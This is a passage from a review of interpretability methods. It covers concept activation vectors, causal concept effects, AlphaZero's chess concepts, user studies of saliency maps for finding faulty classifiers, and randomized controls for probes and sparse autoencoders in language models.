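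To test the vectors, Pahde and colleagues used pairs of pictures that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp printed on a skin photograph, and took the difference in activations as the true direction. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, the pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction, while the usual vectors were better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. The comparison somewhat favors the pattern-based vectors, because they are computed as the difference between the two groups' average activations, which is a natural estimate of the average difference within pairs.

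A more independent test is how the network behaves after a vector is used to correct it. The team trained skin cancer classifiers on data in which a few melanoma pictures had a timestamp, then trained them further with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's vector. With a timestamp on every test picture, a ResNet-18 network's accuracy was 54% before the correction. It rose to 73% with the pattern-based vector and to at most 60% with vectors from four kinds of linear classifier. The pattern-based correction also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%.

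A difference of averages doesn't separate entangled concepts. If every red example is a triangle, the average for red also includes whatever the network computes for triangles. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

### Concepts without a straight boundary

Some concepts have no single direction in activation space. Suppose pictures with a concept have the activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and pictures without it have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, and both groups average (0, 0), so the pattern-based vector is zero. The product of the two activations, a₁a₂, does separate them, since it is 1 with the concept and −1 without it.

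*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) handles such cases by using a kernel classifier to learn a curved boundary instead of a straight one. Another method, concept gradients, describes the concept by a nonlinear function of the activations, whose gradient can differ from picture to picture. For the function a₁a₂, the gradient is (1, 1) at the first concept point and (−1, −1) at the second, so strengthening the concept means moving the activations in opposite directions at the two points.

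Concept regions are more flexible than ordinary concept activation vectors, but they require more computation. Wenkmann and Garreau found that computation time grows with the square of the number of random examples for concept regions, but only in proportion to that number for ordinary vectors. A flexible classifier may also detect a concept that the rest of the network cannot easily extract, so detection is weaker evidence that the network uses the concept.

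### Whether the network uses the concept

Even a well-aimed vector describes a small change to the activations, whereas most users want to know what would happen if the concept appeared in the picture or disappeared from it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define that quantity directly. Been Kim is a coauthor. For a classifier f, an image I and a concept C, the causal concept effect is

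$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big]$$

The *do* means that someone sets the concept and changes nothing else, instead of selecting pictures that already have it. If the average score for "bicycle" is 0.81 with a car in the scene and 0.80 after an editor removes the car, the car's effect is 0.01, however often cars and bicycles appear together in the data.

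Goyal and colleagues tested TCAV on a network trained to classify pictures of a single red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network nevertheless learned to ignore color. It gave the same answer when the researchers recolored a bar, so the causal effect of color was zero, but the TCAV score for color was 1.0.

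They suspect that TCAV went wrong because color was correlated with class. If the examples of "green" came from the same data, most of them were vertical bars, so the vector pointed partly toward "vertical". Because TCAV counts only signs, even a slight tilt toward "vertical" can give an extreme score. When the colors were balanced, TCAV gave the correct result, that color was unimportant.

The causal effect is easy to measure for colored bars but hard for photographs. Measuring the effect of "male" on the class "doctor" would require replacing each man with a woman in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues approximate such edits with a generative model that draws each picture twice from the same random starting point, once with the concept and once without. They acknowledge that this model can also learn the correlation between concepts, and may draw a car whenever it draws a bicycle.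 The causal effect is also an average, so a concept that raises the scores of half the pictures by 0.3 and lowers the scores of the other half by 0.3 has an effect of zero.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) analyze many concepts together, without editing pictures. They object that concept vectors examine each concept separately, as do linear probes, which test whether a linear model can predict a concept from a layer's activations. If a network uses a patient's sex, examining income separately may make it look important just because it is correlated with sex.

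ICON divides the variance of a layer's activations among the concepts and the outcome, and reports what is left unexplained. It first combines the concepts and the outcome into uncorrelated components, then assigns any variance that several concepts share to the strongest contributor. As a simplified example, suppose sex accounts for 30% of the variance and income for 12%, with an overlap of 10 percentage points; ICON would assign 30% to sex and 2% to income.

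They tested ICON on a skin cancer classifier whose training pictures never contained a certain microscope artifact. They then audited it with pictures in which the artifact's correlation with melanoma increased up to 0.94. ICON gave the artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers every time. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%, and the concept vector scores stayed high. In classifiers trained to rely on the artifact, ICON's figure for the output layer rose with the strength of the shortcut, from about 0% to 43%.

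The researchers tested ICON on simulated brain images, where they could change each concept and measure its true importance. In the last hidden layer, ICON assigned 22% of the importance wrongly, compared with 39% for the best of seven other methods. At the logit, an older statistical measure did slightly better than ICON.

ICON's chosen rule for shared variance could credit the wrong concept if the network uses the weaker of two correlated concepts. A concept can also account for variance in a layer without influencing the prediction. In the clean skin cancer classifier, early layers encoded the artifact and later ones filtered it out, so a user has to follow each concept through to the output.

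### Where the concept examples come from

The choice of concept pictures can change the vector even when their label stays the same. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found low cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept learned from different datasets. Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that subtly altering the concept examples can also make the method give misleading results.

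The choice of pictures without the concept also matters. *Explaining Explainability* includes a test on a melanoma classifier, with medical concepts such as regular and irregular blood vessel patterns. The linear classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random pictures. Accuracy rose to 60% to 75% with pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature.

But the vector for regular blood vessels then resembled the one for irregular blood vessels more than any other. Both vectors used the same pictures as examples without the feature, so both may have represented little more than the presence of visible blood vessels. This problem didn't show in the TCAV scores, which were consistent across layers and, as a doctor would expect, high for irregular features in malignant lesions. The researchers nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical vectors could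 give meaningful scores.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds the example pictures itself. It cuts the pictures of a class into segments, runs the segments through the network and groups those with similar activations. Each group becomes a possible concept, and TCAV can filter out the meaningless ones. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) is an interactive tool that includes ACE. By default, it takes 50 pictures per class, cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, and forms ten groups.

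People who looked at ACE's groups found them coherent and meaningful. The method can suggest concepts a user would not have thought of, but it finds only those that appear as patches of pixels. It also uses TCAV to measure which groups matter, so the problems with direction and correlation remain.

### Building the concepts into the network

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that its developers chose, then computes the class from those predictions alone, so the developers don't need a separate test for whether it uses a concept. An eye disease model of this kind might score microaneurysms and new blood vessels, then calculate the grade from the two scores. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the grade changes.

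Developers need concept labels to train a bottleneck model, and the model can use only the concepts on their list. Its concept predictions can also be misleading. *Explaining Explainability* cites a study in which bottleneck models sometimes predicted a concept from parts of the picture far from the object. A model's "beak" score may therefore depend on something other than the beak, even though we can see how the score affects the final answer.

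Developers can also add a bottleneck to a finished network by measuring its activations along a set of concept vectors and training a linear classifier on those measurements. Pahde and colleagues expect the usual vectors to work better here than pattern-based ones, because this use requires detecting a concept rather than moving along its direction.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The most convincing positive results come from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. An image classifier might learn human concepts because people chose its pictures and labels, but AlphaZero never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether its network represents ideas that chess players use. The team included DeepMind and Google Brain researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

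The researchers trained linear models to predict chess concepts from the network's activations. The concepts ranged from the presence of a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop, to an evaluation of the whole position. Conventional chess programs contain formulas for many of these concepts, so the researchers could label any position automatically instead of relying on a small set of examples.

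As their main control, the researchers predicted the same concepts from the raw board. A linear model can count pieces from the board alone, so success with AlphaZero's activations would mean little by itself. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board, which is evidence that the network had computed something relevant. The researchers also tracked each concept through every layer and from the untrained network to the end of training. They repeated the analysis on a second training run, and the concepts developed very similarly.

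Many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. McGrath and colleagues then used sets of human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions. The value of the pieces mattered most at first, while king safety and mobility became important later. These results link the concepts to AlphaZero's play, but the researchers stress that their method measures correlation, not causation. The predictions were incomplete, so AlphaZero's version of a concept may differ from the human one.

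Two other studies tested concepts more directly through behavior. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applied linear probes to an AlphaZero program for the board game Hex and also tested whether the program's play reflected each concept. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters through puzzles. One concept involved controlling the center and making the pieces more active through unusual maneuvers. In one position, AlphaZero moved its bishop to f5 to control a central square, while the grandmaster preferred h5. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose by two out of four between the first and third phases. A gain of this size by one player could come from practice or luck, but the study tested whether a person could use the concept, which a TCAV score does not measure.

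## Whether explanations help people find a faulty model

Developers often use saliency maps to check whether a classifier is faulty. Julius Adebayo, Michael Muelly, Ilaria Liccardi and Been Kim tested this use in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They built classifiers with known faults, checked whether maps from 15 attribution methods revealed them, and asked people to decide whether similar classifiers were ready to sell.

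### Four planted bugs

For the two bugs in the training data, the team used a small convolutional network that classified images as birds or dogs. With normal training, it was 94% accurate.

| Bug | How the team planted it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
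| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | A picture's map looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong |
| Lost weights | Gave an ImageNet classifier random weights, starting from the top layer | Guided backpropagation and several related methods did not react to the upper layers |
| Unfamiliar pictures | Showed clothing pictures to networks trained on other things | The maps looked much like those of a network trained on clothing |

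The network trained on the planted backgrounds was 97% accurate on pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal. The team compared the network's saliency maps with two versions of the correct map. The first marks the whole background evenly and leaves out the animal. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 with it, but VarGrad and a squared form of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second weights the background by the method's own map of that background without the animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 against this version, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98.

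That last comparison is easier to do well on than it looks. A high score means the method treats the background the same way with and without the animal, and an edge detector would do that too. Zhou and colleagues also pointed out that a correct map may include the animal. The experiment shows that many methods can draw attention to a spurious background, but not how accurately they measure the network's reliance on it.

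For mislabeled pictures, the similarity between each picture's two maps was 0.73 to 0.99. Some of this similarity may be correct. The network reached only 93.2% accuracy on its training pictures, which suggests that it did not learn all the wrong labels, and a label it did not learn would have little effect on the map. A different technique looked more promising in a small trial. It ranks training examples by how strongly each one influences the network's error on that same example. To find each of 50 mislabeled pictures, the team had to check an average of 11% of the training set.

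A digit classifier and a clothing classifier produced similar-looking plain gradient maps for pictures of clothing, even though such pictures were unfamiliar to the digit classifier. The maps had a structural similarity of 0.70, and someone comparing them by eye would see the same shirt in both, but the rank correlation between their pixels was about 0.001.

### What 54 people did with the maps

The team recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them had some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each classifier, they saw pictures of four dog breeds with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

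The network classified ten dog breeds. It had four faulty versions: one was trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background (beagles in a canyon, for example), one was trained on completely shuffled labels, one had random weights in its top layer, and one was tested on breeds that were not in its training data. The table gives median ratings for three of the five conditions.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
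|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Shuffled labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the classifiers with shuffled labels, a random top layer or unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, so they would have caught these faults without any maps.

The spurious backgrounds are the more informative case because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the predictions were presumably right and did not reveal the problem. For each method, most people said the maps did not highlight what they expected. Many therefore noticed the problem, yet their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the classifier. With integrated gradients, the average rating was 3.05 for the spurious classifier and 2.81 for the normal one, so these maps did not help people tell the two apart.

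The study had no group that saw predictions without maps. Some people may have noticed from the photographs alone that every beagle was standing in a canyon. Many people are also familiar with dog breeds, and the team notes that users might rely less on the predictions in a field they do not know.

### Spurious features that nobody suspects

Explanations have exposed shortcuts, as Grad-CAM did with the doctors and nurses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) list others in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Researchers used LIME to show that a network recognized wolves by the snow behind them, and others used explanations to show that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts. But in these cases, the researchers often knew or suspected the shortcut beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when researchers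 don't suspect the shortcut.

The team planted one of three features in a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate the stage of bone growth), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the feature, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes:

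$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr\big[\text{prediction with the feature} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without it} \ne j\big]$$

Here j is the class with the planted feature. If 90 of 100 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. The team called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1. This check is stronger than the test with the birds and dogs because it shows that the feature overrides the rest of the picture.

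The table gives structural similarity scores for the hand X-rays. For the first three rows, the team compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the planted feature.

| Network and X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
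| Relies on the blur, blur present | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Tag network compared with normal network, no tag present | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a visible feature. They also marked it to a fair degree when the network ignored it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). Part of this resemblance may come from the measure, since an ideal map is blank almost everywhere and any mostly blank map will match it there. Even so, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it unless the user can compare the map with one from a network known to ignore the tag. No method marked the blur reliably.

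The last row of the table simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give such a user no clear warning. This doesn't follow from the scores alone, because the team's rule of thumb counts 0.35 to 0.39 as weak similarity. But maps from two normal networks might differ just as much, and the paper gives no figure for that. The user also has only one network, and so has nothing to compare its maps with.

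This condition is hard mainly because a map cannot mark something that isn't in the picture. To discover the tag, the user has to choose an X-ray that shows it, ask for the map of the class it predicts, and realize that the bright patch has no medical meaning. Suppose 2% of a hospital's X-rays have the tag and an engineer inspects 20 at random. The probability that none of them has it is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

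Someone who suspects that the model relies on the tag can go straight to an X-ray that has one. Other shortcuts have no particular location in the image. For example, Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which a heatmap may be unable to show.

TCAV has a similar difficulty, because the user must name each concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it struggled with the blur even when they tested for it. When the team tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the normal and the spurious networks. ACE did not solve this problem, although it collects its own concepts by cutting up pictures. Its software cut out the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples,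 and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The team also ranked training pictures by how much they influenced a prediction. When the network relied on the tag, the top-ranked pictures for a tagged X-ray included more tagged ones. They also came from the correct class more often, which could make the faulty network look more trustworthy to someone who had not noticed the tags.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective even for unknown features.

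### Warning people about the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a larger user study, with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group about possible spurious features and did not tell the other. This time a control condition showed only predictions. The participants again judged dog-breed classifiers on the five-point scale, with these median ratings:

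| What people saw | Normal, not warned | Spurious, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the spurious classifier. When people were warned, only TCAV did, and the team limits this result to visible features. TCAV had an advantage in the warned group because its chart can list the suspected feature by name, so people don't have to spot it in a heatmap.

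The results are a little better for explanations than the abstract suggests. Unwarned people rated the spurious classifier one point lower with SmoothGrad or TCAV than with predictions alone, and both differences were statistically significant. The explanations made them less willing to recommend it, but they still did not reject it. A one-point difference calls for caution, because people who were warned but saw no explanations rated the spurious classifier one point higher than the normal one.

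Earlier user studies suggest that people can struggle to find a model's faults even when the explanation is accurate. In one that Adebayo and colleagues cite, people saw a linear model of house prices with its coefficients, which describe the model exactly, and still found it hard to spot its mistakes. In another, layer-wise relevance propagation helped people understand an image classifier but was of limited help in predicting its output on new pictures. A large study of image tasks found that saliency maps helped people no more than similar training pictures did. These results fit the earlier finding that workers using saliency maps correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time.

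### Doctors grading eye disease with integrated gradients

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey in which clinicians saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions, so doctors may want explanations for reasons other than finding a model's faults. A convincing heatmap could serve that purpose even when the network is wrong, so it matters whether the heatmap makes the decisions more accurate.

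Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested this at Google. Ten ophthalmologists graded diabetic retinopathy in 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients. They worked without help, with the network's predicted grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. The researchers compared the doctors' grades with a reference standard that experts agreed on. The table shows how well the doctors detected moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases they caught, and specificity is the share of other cases they correctly cleared.

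| Help | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 72.3–86.5% | 96.6% |
| Grades | 87.5% | 85.1–89.9% | 96.1% |
| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 84.9–92.5% | 95.5% |

Almost all the improvement came with the grades. If 100 of 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, then on these averages doctors shown the grades would catch about 8 more of them and raise 4 or 5 more false alarms. With the heatmap added, they would catch about 1 more and raise about 5 more false alarms, but differences that small could be due to chance.

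Across all five grades, heatmaps improved accuracy for patients with the disease and reduced it for patients without it. Both effects were statistically significant. A heatmap always has some brightest areas, which may lead doctors to see disease in a healthy eye, though the trial did not test this explanation. Doctors were more confident and took longer with either kind of help, but their grading time fell during the experiment, most sharply with heatmaps.

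Google's research site has a different version of the abstract for *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), which is more favorable to heatmaps. It reports on 9 ophthalmologists and 1,804 images, so its figures do not match the published ones. For diseased eyes, the doctors gave exactly the right grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the network's grades and 61.5% with both grades and heatmaps. The network alone was right 57.5% of the time. Heatmaps helped most when the image was poor, when the network was uncertain about a diseased eye, or when doctors tended to overlook a sign such as scars from laser treatment.

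In Google's December 2018 announcement of the results, *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, Sayres and Krause wrote that the grades and heatmaps had significantly improved the doctors' accuracy. They did not mention the loss of accuracy on healthy eyes, and in both of their example cases the doctors saw the grades without a heatmap.

The trial is the best evidence here that heatmaps can help experts in some cases. It doesn't show that they help experts find a faulty network, because all the doctors worked with a good one. It also didn't test heatmaps from another source, such as a randomized network or a simple lesion detector, so any benefit may have come from pointing doctors to suspicious areas rather than from explaining the grade.

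### Comparing maps with experts' judgments

Researchers can also ask radiologists to mark where they see disease and compare the marks with the maps. Saporta, Gui and colleagues, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions commonly diagnosed from chest X-rays. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark on small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, as its coarse grid would suggest. Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the network was more confident, but users are more likely to want an explanation when the network is unsure.

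Locating lesions with saliency maps can be even harder in three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer* (2025), a radiologist with five years of experience rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core. The paper proposes a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

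None of these comparisons can show whether a map is wrong or the network relies on the wrong part of the image. In a glaucoma study, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, most maps for eyes with the disease in the researchers' own dataset highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, where doctors also look. On pictures from other sources, the networks were less accurate and this pattern disappeared. The networks may have stopped relying on the right area, in which case the change in the maps was a useful warning. The researchers also mention known weaknesses of the maps themselves, such as saturation.

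Randomization can help distinguish the two explanations. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2020) combined randomization tests with a comparison against experts' marks. They tested eight methods on two datasets, one with outlines of the abnormality and one with the looser marks used for detection. Five methods failed the model randomization test on the first dataset and two on the second. At least three therefore failed on only one dataset, which shows that passing on one kind of medical image doesn't guarantee passing on another. All eight methods failed at least one of the study's criteria, and most gave less repeatable results than networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities.

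Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network to locate disease. This is sensible for a doctor who wants to know where to look, but it doesn't explain the original classifier. The separate network can outline the diseased area correctly even when the classifier relies on a hospital tag in the image.

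## Random controls for explanations of language models

A language model predicts the next token of a text, and each of its layers computes a vector of activations for every token. Researchers search these vectors for concepts, much as they do in image classifiers. To test whether a convincing result depends on anything the model learned, they have randomized the labels, the language model itself, or part of the explanation method.

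### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech. The linear classifier used to compute a concept activation vector is a probe, and so are the linear models that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero. If a probe is accurate, the activations may represent the property clearly, or the probe may have learned the task from its training labels.

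Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels as well. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be a verb and "run" always a preposition. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

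$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

The 2018 shuffled-label test retrained the classifier that the maps were supposed to explain. A control task leaves the language model alone and retrains only the probe. Hewitt and Liang got these results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
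|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe's accuracy of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe did almost as well on random tags. A probe with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 was almost as accurate on the real tags but much less accurate on the random ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, a probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

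They also tried an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. A linear probe on this network tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. On the random tags, the probe was right 75.7% of the time with the untrained network and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe must rely more on what the trained layer learned, because individual words are harder to identify from it. The part-of-speech accuracies alone would suggest that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

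*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too simple. A lookup table with no learned parameters can solve it for every word in the training data, whereas in real language the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. Accuracy on these tags also depends on the activations, since it dropped substantially when the probes used a model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang's figures of 75.7% and 65.2% support this. Low selectivity is therefore a warning that a probe could have memorized its answers, but not proof that it did. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still applies a control task, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents control tasks as a baseline.

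### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A probe needs labeled examples of a concept, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without any labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The numbers z_j are the SAE's own activations, called latents, and nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and x is (3, 4). The SAE could write x as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but training favors 5 times the third, which needs only one latent. The method assumes that a model represents more concepts than it has units, giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. Researchers usually have a second language model label each latent from passages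 in which it is active.

### Scoring latents from untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the 2018 randomization idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the trained model
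- the model with random weights throughout
- the model with random weights but its trained word embeddings
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding

For the second and third versions, they drew the random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe each latent from text in which it was active. To score a description, they marked tokens in new passages and asked the language model which passages had the right tokens marked. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

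In the paper's plots of these scores, the curves for the trained and randomized versions of the largest model overlap, so destroying everything the model had learned made little difference. Random embeddings, which destroy the identity of the input words, brought its score close to chance (0.5). The gap between the trained and randomized versions was wider for the smallest model.

One likely reason is that the randomized models' latents often respond to a single word, which is easy to describe. For example, one latent in the untrained model was active on the word "papers", while one in the trained model was most active on "development" in passages about economic growth. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but not of the randomized ones. Some latents in the trained models were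 active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure that is already in language. If the input is x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries and the columns of D are directions, then a layer with weights W turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change, but the same few entries of z remain active, so an SAE could still find them. In small experiments, a random network with ReLUs also seemed to make its inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

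They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned, and they recommend routine comparisons with random models. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and they cite a study of chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. The main experiments cover one family of models and one text collection. An earlier version of the paper had a broader title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

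### Randomizing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model unchanged and randomized part of the SAE instead. One version had a fixed random dictionary (frozen decoder). Another had fixed random weights in the part that computes the latents (frozen encoder). A third let each dictionary direction change, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more (soft-frozen decoder). The table gives results for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Its rows come from SAEs with different settings, so figures can be compared only within a row.

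| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The detection result is the most damaging for the usual measures, because random directions did as well as learned ones. With 73,728 latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues make the broader claim that their baselines match trained SAEs on all the measures, but this depends mainly on the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. Its directions can take the form

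$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training can therefore give d a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction u. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, positive or negative. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

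Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four kinds of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found only 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict against SAEs.

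### Detecting and steering concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents, and another language model wrote most of the example texts. The simplest method is the difference of means that Pahde and colleagues used for their pattern-based vectors.

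For detection, AUROC measured how well each method ranked texts with the concept above texts without it. For steering, the researchers added a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations while the model answered an instruction. A language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, being relevant to the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and any zero gives 0.

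| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than changing its activations with any of these directions. A new method that learns one direction for both tasks came closer, with a steering score of 0.543.

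The probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means was more than twice as good at steering. This fits Pahde and colleagues' argument that the direction that best separates two groups may not be the best one for adding the concept.

Word counts are a control like the edge detectors in tests of saliency maps, because they don't use Gemma's activations. Their score of 0.914 shows that a method can detect these concepts well without revealing anything about the model. The test also provides little evidence about the faithfulness of integrated gradients, because the method was used here to detect concepts rather than to explain a prediction.

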